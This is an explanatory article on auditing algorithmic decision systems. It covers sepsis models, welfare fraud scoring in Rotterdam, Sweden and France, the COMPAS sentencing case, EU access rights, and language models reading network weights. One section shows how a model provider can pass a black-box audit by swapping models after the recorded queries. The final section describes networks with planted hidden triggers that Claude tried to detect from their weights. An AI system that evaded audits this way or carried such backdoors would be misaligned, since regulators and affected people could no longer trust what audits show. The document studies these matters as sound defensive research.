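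To find such differences, an auditor must choose which groups to compare. Dutta and colleagues also compared results by race and found a slightly higher AUC for Black patients (0.92) than for White patients (0.88). That comparison alone would not have revealed the weaker results among admitted patients.

### When alerts change the outcomes

Once staff start acting on a model's alerts, its later results depend partly on what they do. In an invented example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody sees the alerts, 50 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 develop sepsis. If staff see the alerts, early treatment might prevent 30 of the 50 cases. Or it might prevent none, while the alerts lead staff to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 patients who have organ trouble from another cause and are then recorded as having sepsis.

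| Invented example | Alerts hidden | Alerts prevent 30 cases | Alerts add 10 false diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients recorded as having sepsis | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Other patients recorded as having sepsis | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Alerts that seem right | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Recorded cases flagged | 83% | 67% | 86% |

The model flags the same people in every column, but it appears to perform worst when its alerts prevent sepsis and best when they lead to wrong diagnoses.

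Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the second kind of distortion may have inflated their results, because doctors were already seeing the new model's alerts. They give two reasons to think the effect was small: recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The unchanged rates are weaker evidence than they seem, since prevented cases and false diagnoses could cancel out.

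Running a model silently, so that nobody sees its scores, avoids this problem. Dutta and colleagues did this before their hospitals decided whether to use the model. The four health systems in the other study could not run both versions silently because their staff depended on the alerts. A hospital's best chance to test a model is therefore before adopting it.

A silent test can't show whether alerts help patients. To find that out, a hospital has to compare patients whose doctors see the alerts with similar patients whose doctors don't, as in a drug trial. Doctors trust lithium because patients do better with it, and an AUC doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

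The evidence on whether using Epic's first model improves care is mixed. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomized trial in its emergency department. When staff could see the warnings, flagged patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than flagged patients who received usual care. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any faster when the model was used.

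## Welfare fraud models: audits with and without the case files

A welfare office finds fraud only among the people it investigates, so a fraud model fitted to past investigations has no training cases from people officials never checked. A hospital testing a sepsis model, by contrast, has some record of what happened to every patient, including those who never set off an alert.

Outsiders have examined four welfare fraud models in Europe, each with different access. Rotterdam gave journalists its model and, by accident, most of its training data. Sweden's social insurance agency refused to give journalists anything, but a supervisory body had a file of outcomes. Campaigners in France obtained the model's code. Amsterdam gave reporters access to its model, which the city could not get to work.

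### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a model to rank its 30,000 or so welfare recipients, and each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 with the highest scores. In some investigations officials checked documents, and in others they searched people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. The outcome label was "fraud" or "no fraud", but "fraud" included honest mistakes.

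Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for models like this, and only Rotterdam handed one over. The city withheld the training data to protect privacy but sent charts of each factor's distribution. The reporters found the individual records, without names or postcodes, in the code behind the charts. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that the city had by then been using or revising the system for six years.

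Like Epic's revised sepsis model, this model consists of small decision trees. Each of its 500 trees applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person is a woman, and produces a number. The computer adds the 500 numbers and rescales the total to a score between 0 and 1. The result of one test can determine which test comes next, so the same fact can raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all. The 315 inputs include age, sex, district, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

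The reporters used altered cases to test the effect of being a woman, a method the auditors of the liver score had also used, because nobody could work out that effect by reading up to 4,500 questions. They made two copies of the training file, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. They also compared the scores of men and women in the original file.

| Comparison | Real people in the file | Only this characteristic changed |
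|---|---|---|
| Women's average score, compared with men's | 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents' share of the top tenth, compared with their share of the file | 1.7 times | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Chance of a flag without the Dutch language requirement, compared with having passed it | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |

The first column shows whom the model would flag, and the second shows what it responds to. Most of the excess among parents came from things that go along with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women's other characteristics partly offset the penalty for being a woman, so the first column understates it.

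Changing one input at a time can produce impossible people, such as a parent with no children. The reporters found more than 130 such dependencies and changed the linked inputs together. They also combined characteristics they already knew raised the score. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the top tenth of scores as a single Dutch man. The reporters constructed these two profiles as extremes, so the figure is weak evidence of the typical gap between migrants and other people.

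### What the case file added

To test altered cases, the reporters needed the model and realistic profiles of people. They also built an artificial population, which gave mostly similar results. But they needed the real training data to see how few young people the model had learned from.

The file covered 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023). Only 52 of the people investigated were under 27, whereas a representative file of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next one, and being young raised the score. Even if the city had picked those 52 at random, a fraud rate estimated from so few people could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The finished trees don't mark young people's scores as less certain than anyone else's.

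Internal documents also showed that about half of the training cases had the label "fraud", while random checks found some kind of violation in only about 21% of recipients. The city had mixed random checks with anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, which targeted a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighborhood.

The reporters never received the labels or the reason for each investigation. They could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether women had broken the rules more often. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find violations in 21% of recipients, checks on the people the model flagged would find them in about 32%, and about two-thirds of those flagged would have done nothing wrong.

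Rotterdam accepted the findings. It said that it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests, that it had changed the inputs four times without removing the bias, and that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The model's code included a script for checking whether the model over-selected certain groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script. The city had suspended the model in 2021. It told the reporters it was designing a replacement but would not share the details.

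### How suspicion becomes a weight

Researchers call a model's outcome labels selective when they exist only for people whom someone chose to check. Such labels can mislead, as an invented example shows. In City A, 10,000 women and 10,000 men receive welfare, and 10% of each group are breaking the rules. The city investigates 1,000 women because of tips, half of which are right. It also investigates all 1,000 male recipients in one neighborhood and finds that 10% are breaking the rules. City B has the same number of recipients but chooses whom to investigate at random. Half of all the women receiving welfare there are breaking the rules, so its investigations would also find violations by about half of the women checked.

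| Invented example | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fraud, women | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Recorded fraud, men | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Fitted weight on being a woman | +2.20 | +2.20 |
| AUC on the records | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Women breaking the rules, whole city | 10% | 50% |
| Men breaking the rules, whole city | 10% | 10% |
| AUC on the whole city | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The weight describes the recipients correctly in City B, but in City A it reflects that following up tips uncovers more fraud than checking a whole neighborhood does, and it is no better than chance for choosing whom to investigate. Testing the model on records held back from fitting would not reveal this, because those records come from the same investigations.

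Using the model in City A makes the problem harder to correct. If the city now investigates only women, chosen at random, it will find fraud in about 10% of them instead of the 50% it expected. An attentive official might notice the difference, but the new records will contain no men, so the city can't learn from them that men break the rules just as often.

A small random sample would distinguish the cities. Checking 200 women and 200 men should find about 20 cases of fraud in each group in City A, and about 100 among the women and 20 among the men in City B. If the city had recorded why it investigated each person, an auditor could instead exclude the cases that came from tips and neighborhood checks. Rotterdam ran random checks, so someone with its complete files could have made this comparison.

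Another mistake is to count everyone the city never investigated as honest. Suppose a city checks 2,000 of 10,000 migrants and 500 of 10,000 other recipients, all at random, and finds fraud in 10% of those checked in each group. The city would then have recorded 200 cases among the migrants and 50 among the others. A model fitted to all 20,000 people would rate migrants as four times as likely to commit fraud, only because officials had checked four times as many of them.

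### Sweden: outcomes without a model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which claims to investigate for temporary parental allowance, which compensates parents who stay home with a sick child. For three years, the agency rejected information requests from Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters. When the reporters asked for figures they knew the agency had already published in its annual reports, it told them the figures were confidential.

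A supervisory body, the ISF, had studied the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat people equally. The ISF gave the reporters the data file behind its study, which the agency had refused to give them. The file listed 6,129 investigations from 2017 and whether each had found a mistake in the application. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the other 1,047 were a random sample.

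Unlike City A's data, the random sample can be used to estimate how many people in each group make mistakes, whether or not the model would have picked them. The reporters scaled the sample up to all 977,730 applicants to estimate how often the model flagged people who had made no mistake.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of a flag despite no mistake | Share of flags that found a mistake |
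|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 times | 3 times | 1.09 times |

The last two columns can both be correct for people with a foreign background, although they seem to conflict. Suppose the model flags 100 of 10,000 people with a foreign background and 40 of 10,000 others, and that 50% of the flags in the first group and 42% in the second are right. The flags are more reliable for the first group, but the model wrongly flags 50 people in that group and only 23 in the other. An agency can therefore correctly cite the reliability of the flags, while its critics correctly cite the number of people wrongly investigated.

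The model's treatment of women is harder to defend. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected them more often and was less often right when it did. These ratios all apply to a small risk, though, since the model selected only about 0.5% of applicants. The comparison also assumes that investigators looked equally hard at randomly sampled and model-selected cases. Random sampling removes bias in who gets checked, but investigators may still search longer when they expect to find something.

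The agency also had to judge which mistakes to call fraud. For its public estimates, it counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as intentional, which covered nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. Requiring four days would have cut that to about 6%. The agency would not explain why it had chosen two.

It did not dispute the reporters' analysis, but argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision, and that its models do better than random selection. The 2017 results would also have passed its own equal-treatment test. In the test's first step, a group fails if its share of the model's selections is half or double its share of the random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of selections could fall to just above 22% without failing,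 which is about 3.5 women selected for every man. People with degrees failed this step, but the second step cleared them.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the welfare agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The welfare agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now received absence data from employers, which should be fairly accurate.

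Even after withdrawing one model, the agency may be treating people unequally elsewhere without knowing it. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), from Sweden's national audit office, examined seven agencies, including this one, and found that they knew little about the risk of ethnic discrimination in their own decisions. Officials were unsure how to study it without breaking the rules on personal data. Privacy law can therefore hinder an agency's own audit as well as an outsider's.

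### France: weights without cases

CNAF, which runs family benefits in France, scores the files of 13.8 million households for the risk of overpayment. In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, Bastien Le Querrec of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net says the group asked for the source code and CNAF refused, citing the fight against fraud. In December 2022, the commission that reviews such refusals advised that CNAF could keep the current version secret but had to release old ones. The group received versions from 2011 and 2014, with some criteria blacked out because CNAF still used them.

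The campaigners scored invented households and found that the score rose as a household accumulated signs of hardship, such as low income. The old code also targeted people who received the allowance for disabled adults. In 2024 a coalition asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. The application, which Amnesty International (2024) published, challenges CNAF's failure to grant an earlier request to stop.

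On January 15, 2026, CNAF published the code of a new model for detecting overpayments of more than 600 euros over six months. According to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles*, the release included the weights and a list of the factors that CNAF had left out. CNAF says that fewer than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024 used this kind of scoring (1% would be 315,000 checks), and that a person decides whether to go ahead with each one. Minutes from CNAF's ethics working group offer some support for the second claim, since they show that staff had not checked 37% of the previous model's highest-scoring files within a year.

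Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that the training cases remain closed. It also reports that CNAF changed the algorithm to exclude nationality, sex and exact address, and dropped disability benefits because they were too weakly linked to the overpayments it had found. Receiving the minimum income benefit or the top-up for low-paid workers still raises a household's score. CNAF says this is because it recalculates these benefits every quarter from income that people report themselves, so they have more chances to make mistakes.

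CNAF's explanation is plausible, but the published weights can't confirm it. An auditor would want to know how often random checks found overpayments among these households and among others. The new model may allow an indirect test, because it has separate parts for the periods before and after March 2025, when the quarterly forms began to arrive already filled in. That change should prevent many mistakes. If CNAF fitted the second part to cases from the new period and its explanation is right, these benefits should have a smaller weight in that part than in the first.

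La Quadrature du Net does not think publishing the code settles the matter. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), it says it obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that acknowledged discriminatory effects. In a 2026 court filing, it adds that five days after publishing the new code, CNAF sent the court a brief that still defended secrecy and did not mention the release.

By then 25 organizations had joined the case. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, had also told the court in an opinion that there seemed to be a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*. The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026 and wants the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

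### How access shaped the argument

| System | What outsiders had | What they could establish | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | The model and the inputs of its training cases, without labels | What raises a score, and which groups the file barely covers | Whether high-scoring groups break the rules more often |
| Sweden | Outcomes for 6,129 people, including a random sample | Which groups the model wrongly flags more often | Which inputs are responsible |
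| France | Code and weights | Which circumstances raise a score | Whether the training cases justify those weights |

Outsiders' access also affected how an agency could reply. If auditors know only that a characteristic raises the score, the agency can answer that people with that characteristic do make more mistakes. CNAF says this about the minimum income benefit, and outsiders cannot check the claim. The Swedish agency could not say the same about women because the random sample contradicted it, so the agency had to argue that an investigation does no harm.

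Outcomes for about a thousand randomly chosen people were therefore more useful for answering this question than Rotterdam's model with nearly 13,000 sets of inputs. They were of little use for fixing the Swedish model, because the reporters could not tell whether it used sex directly or reached the same result through other inputs, such as income or working hours. The reporters also could not examine outcomes for women with a foreign background, because the ISF had supplied each characteristic in a separate file and the files could not be linked.

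### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Rotterdam never ran its bias script, and CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. But Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation, and it let reporters analyze the result. The city had the weights, the training cases and the labels, and it adjusted the model after finding that early versions wrongly flagged some groups too often. In a pilot on real applications, the model was again biased, this time against different groups, and the city abandoned the project.

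Selective labels are one possible reason why full access might not be enough, though they may not be what went wrong in Amsterdam. Suppose the builders in the invented example notice the gap between women and men, and reweight the training cases until both groups have the same recorded rate of fraud. This removes a false difference in City A but hides a real one in City B, where the model will then miss many of the women who are breaking the rules. The builders have every record and every weight in both cities, but the two files are identical, so they can't tell whether reweighting is right unless they know how officials chose the cases or check some new ones.

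## What courts, regulators and outside assessors may see

The people who examined the welfare models relied on records requests, an accidental leak and, in Amsterdam, an invitation. Someone a model has scored can also go to court, and a regulator can demand material that a journalist can only request. How much litigants and regulators see varies considerably, and a right to an explanation usually doesn't include access to the training cases.

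### A sentence informed by a secret score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included his COMPAS risk scores, all three of which were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

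In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check a score whose weights the vendor kept secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal without a dissent. Earlier cases had established that defendants must be able to see the report behind a sentence so that they can deny or explain what is in it. The court found those cases only partly comparable, because Loomis and the judge had seen the same copy of the report. It showed his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers entered for him, such as 12 previous arrests, and he could challenge any that were wrong.

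Checking the answers is useful. One New York prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 after a single answer changed. But neither the defendant nor the judge can tell from the answers whether the formula gives any answer too much weight.

The secrecy also left the court unsure how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said that it counted being a man as a risk factor. The State said that it used the same assessment for everyone and then compared each person with others of the same sex. These accounts have opposite consequences, because men reoffend more often on average. A weight on being male would raise a man's score, while comparing him only with other men would tend to lower it. The court concluded that COMPAS's use of sex made it more accurate, without settling what that use was. (The surrogate that Tan and colleagues later fitted to the Florida scores understated men's risk, which fits the State's account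 better but doesn't prove it.)

Loomis also pointed out that nobody had shown COMPAS to be accurate in Wisconsin. The state had adopted it for its corrections staff in 2012 but had not completed a validation study. A New York study found the score satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system could not recommend using it on individuals. A 2010 study there found it reliable overall, but its violence score fell below the usual standard. The justices said they could not evaluate this research.

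Suppose that 60% of people with a score of 8 reoffend in the national sample, but only 40% of those in Wisconsin do. A Wisconsin judge who relies on the national figure will overestimate the risk by half. The judge could not detect this error from the defendant's answers, but a study that followed up a few hundred local people with that score would reveal it.

The court did not require such a study, or disclosure of the weights. It required warnings instead. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores had to tell the judge that:

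- the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- the comparison is with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change
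- the corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for treatment, supervision and parole, and its makers did not develop it for sentencing

The court also limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis's judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this.

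These limits reduce the harm a bad score can do, but the warnings don't help anyone correct it. A judge who reads that the weights are secret and the local accuracy unknown still can't tell whether a defendant's 8 should have been a 5 or a 10. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Over her objection, the court had also refused a brief from the vendor.

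### What a rejected phone customer can demand

A dispute in Austria over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month led to a stronger right. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally.

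The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is fully automated. After a court in Vienna asked what that required, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the applicant, CK, could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The agency also had to explain any difference between its real assessment and the score she had received.

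According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the person assessed must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible to her, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. The judges suggested that the agency might satisfy the requirement by telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

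This is the altered-case method applied to one person. The agency might say that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she had actually lived there for four years, she could get the error corrected. But she couldn't judge whether people who have moved recently are more likely to default, because that depends on the training cases, which the right to an explanation of the procedure does not cover.

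CK also had reason to doubt any further explanation from the agency. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The agency said it had trade secrets to protect, and the list might also contain other people's data.

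The EU judges ruled that a company that objects to disclosure on trade secret grounds must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access. A judge, rather than the customer, may therefore check the formula, but the company can't avoid the check simply by calling the formula a trade secret. In Wisconsin, even the justices decided the case without seeing the weights.

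### Training data before source code

The right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Many agencies say that a person makes the final decision, as CNAF does about its checks on French households, so the right may not apply to their decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses this gap for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Its *Article 86* lets people ask for an explanation when an organization uses such a system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it may not be able to say much about the weights if it bought the score from someone else.

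National regulators can see far more. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires builders of high-risk systems to give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. Regulators can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and tests and checks based on the data and documentation were not enough. The article does not mention weights, so a regulator might have to argue that they count as documentation or code.

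French campaigners could read the published code and weights but not the cases. A regulator with the training data for a welfare model could check how many cases came from random checks and what those checks found. It would still learn nothing about groups that officials had never investigated. It must also keep what it sees confidential, so the public may get its conclusions without the evidence.

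In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Articles 74 and 86 were not postponed, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were, so the two articles probably have little to apply to before then.

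The EU AI Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2027 without ever having to show a regulator the training data under Article 74. Its customers would still have their rights under the GDPR.

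A right of access also depends on the data still existing. The July amendment allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision, including those whose systems run on their own general-purpose AI models, to keep data and documents. But the office can't recover cases that a company has already destroyed.

Another part of the amendment may make some data harder to audit. It lets builders use sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias when other data would not be enough. This should help agencies such as the Swedish ones that were unsure how to study discrimination lawfully. But builders must not let other parties access this information, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the information's retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An outside auditor who arrives later may therefore be unable to repeat the check.

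The original Act let equality bodies request documentation about high-risk systems themselves. Under the amended version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, they must ask the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, to get it for them. If the documents don't settle whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask that regulator to organize technical tests. Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) objected to the change while it was still a proposal, warning of delays and refusals in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*. Under the final text, regulators must respond without undue delay, and equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

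### Assessors whom AI companies invite

Developers of the most capable language models also voluntarily give some outside assessors access to their models. For example, METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate AI models, have each tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. What such assessors may see and publish depends on their agreement with the company.

An assessor can test a model in this way without reading its training data, which the company is free to withhold. Article 74 of the AI Act gives regulators a legal right to see training data, but only for high-risk systems.

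### How much access is enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should be able to demand more than a model's outputs. They point out that an auditor who can only submit inputs has to look for failures largely by trial and error. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, search the model's internal workings for the cause, and retrain it slightly to see whether an unwanted ability is absent or merely suppressed. They also want auditors to have documentation, code and data, which can help trace a problem to its source. To prevent leaks, they propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work in secure facilities.

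Cen and Alur set a lower minimum, concluding that auditors should always have black-box access and that any further access should depend on its benefits and drawbacks. The drawbacks include risks to trade secrets and privacy, slower audits, and results that are harder to compare between companies. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a claim, such as that a lender obeys the law, and looks for evidence strong enough to reject it. On this view, an auditor who can test the claim using outputs alone does not need the weights.

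Cen and Alur don't think black-box access is always enough, so the two sides are closer than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. In practice, they disagree about who has to justify an exception. Casper and colleagues' position puts more pressure on the company to explain why it is withholding something, while Cen and Alur's puts more on the auditor to explain why access is needed. Under the AI Act, regulators get the training data they need for their work by default but have to make a case for the source code.

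The right answer also depends on the model. Three queries were enough to recover the weights of the two-factor endocarditis score. Casper and colleagues' argument is much stronger for a language model, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

### When no choice of questions helps

An auditor with only black-box access cannot always make up for it by choosing queries carefully. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) considers a provider that may change its model after the audit, as long as the new model still gives the answers the auditor recorded. The paper proves that if the provider's models can fit any data, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling for estimating something like the gap in approval rates between two groups, even if the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers.

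If an auditor knows nothing about the form of a decision rule, an answer about one person reveals nothing about anyone else. But suppose that a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, all with different incomes, and the auditor knows that it approves everyone above some income. To find the gap between men's and women's approval rates, the auditor can line up the applicants by income and ask about someone in the middle. If the lender would approve that person, the cutoff must be lower, and if not, it must be higher. Each answer halves the possibilities, so 11 queries locate the cutoff and reveal the decision for every applicant.

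Now suppose the lender's model can approve any combination of people. The auditor asks about 100 men and 100 women, and the lender approves 50 of each. The lender can then switch to a model that repeats those 200 answers, approves the other 900 men and rejects the other 900 women.

| Invented example | Income cutoff | Model that can fit any data |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 11 | 200 |
| Decisions the auditor can be sure of | All 2,000 | 200 |
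| Men approved after the switch | Unchanged | 950 of 1,000 |
| Women approved after the switch | Unchanged | 50 of 1,000 |

The auditor's records show no gap, but the real gap is 90 percentage points. The lender could have produced the same result whichever 100 men and 100 women the auditor had picked, so picking them carefully doesn't help.

A random sample doesn't prevent the switch either. But if the lender keeps the same model, a random sample of this size will usually estimate the gap to within about 13 points, while a sample chosen another way might be badly unrepresentative.

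Real models fall between these extremes. Godinot and colleagues tested several common types and found that the more flexible ones were harder to audit reliably. To cheat, a lender would need to reproduce only the 200 recorded answers and could run any model it liked on everyone else.

A regulator could prevent a lender from changing its model unnoticed by keeping a copy of the weights and checking that the lender was still using them. This would be useful even if nobody could interpret the weights. The regulator could also examine the lender's past decisions about real applicants, as the Swedish supervisory body did with past investigations, since changing the model wouldn't alter rejections the lender had already sent.

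## Language models that read clinical networks from their weights

A regulator can keep a copy of a network's weights much more easily than it can understand them. A doctor can read an additive pneumonia model one graph at a time, but in a neural network the effect of each weight depends on many others. In November 2026 several research groups tested whether a language model could interpret a network by reading its weights.

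### Reading weights and running code

On November 2, 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three colleagues published a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Astra worked out from a network's weights that the network played the video game Pong. Astra also changed 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and Qwen's score on a math test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

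Takehi and colleagues called both tasks "weight-space programming", but Astra used different methods for them. For the game networks, it had only the printed weights and a description of the inputs. For Qwen, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), it used a Python environment and studied Qwen's answers to practice problems. It found that Qwen kept repeating itself, so 93% of its test answers hit the length limit. After the edit, 33% did. Much of the gain probably came from letting Qwen finish its answers.

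*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes the criticism that followed. The most pointed came from a blogger named Honnibal, who objected that the post had presented reading weights and running code as one ability. The paper also cites a rerun by the Alan Turing Institute, which reproduced the identification of game networks and found that accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. So Astra's answers depended on the weights, at least for small networks.

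An auditor needs white-box access if the language model audits a network by reading its weights, but black-box access might be enough if the model mainly needs to run the network and do calculations.

### Radiotherapy networks with planted flaws

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested reading alone. Their networks screened requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans. Each network took eight numbers, such as the dose wanted across the tumor target, and either sent the request to automated planning or escalated it to a physicist. A written protocol required escalation if at least one of these rules applied:

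- the dose wanted across the target is higher than the cap on its hottest spot
- too much of the jawbone lies inside the target for the jawbone's dose limit to be achievable
- the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows
- the request names an organ or other structure missing from the patient's file

The researchers planted flaws through synthetic training cases. For 12 networks, one rule applied only when another did too, so a network could get every case right without using the first rule. For example, if every request that broke the jawbone rule also broke the hot-spot rule, the network didn't need any information about the jawbone. Test cases from the same source would not reveal the flaw.

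Three other networks learned a radiation dose threshold for the spinal cord that was wrong by 3 gray (Gy). Another three learned a hidden trigger that let through requests with a missing structure if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cc. The last three had no planted flaw.

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, received the protocol and the printed weights of one network at a time. It had no training cases or tools and could not run the network. It had to decide whether the network followed the protocol, describe any deviation and return corrected weights. The researchers then tested its claims and repairs on about 420,000 requests.

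| Planted flaw | Found from the weights | Found by a simple statistic | Found with up to 150 test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule ignored | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Guessing does not explain the 16 successes in the first column. When Claude received the same instructions without the weights, it picked the jawbone rule as the most likely problem all three times, and predicted that the network would escalate too many requests, although the planted flaw made it escalate too few. With the weights, it named the correct rule for all nine networks that ignored one of the other three rules.

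A shifted threshold is visible in a single unit of the network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result on only if it is positive. For example, a unit might have a weight of +2 on the lowest achievable cord dose, −2 on the cord limit, and a constant of −0.52. The network divides doses by 10, so each gray by which the lowest achievable dose exceeds the limit adds 0.2, and the unit switches on when the excess passes 2.6 Gy. The protocol requires escalation for any excess above zero. Anyone who has the protocol can see the error from these three numbers, and changing the constant to 0 corrects it.

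In the three networks with this flaw, the first cord unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy, compared with 0.03 Gy or less in every other network that had such a unit. Claude calculated these switch-on points. Its repairs changed only the constants of one to three units.

An ignored rule is also easy to see, because the weights on its inputs are small. Nusrat and Nusrat identified the ignored rule every time with a short calculation that compared the sizes of these weights. But that calculation missed the shifted thresholds, which needed a separate one, and the researchers designed both knowing which flaws they had planted. Claude had the advantage of not needing to be told what kind of flaw to look for.

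Testing the networks was faster than reading their weights. Claude took two or three minutes per network when it could submit requests and see the scores but not the weights, and from several minutes to tens of minutes when it read the weights. An ordinary program that compared all 21 networks with the protocol on about 400,000 requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. A hospital with that program would not need the networks, but they serve as stand-ins for models whose intended behavior is harder to write down.

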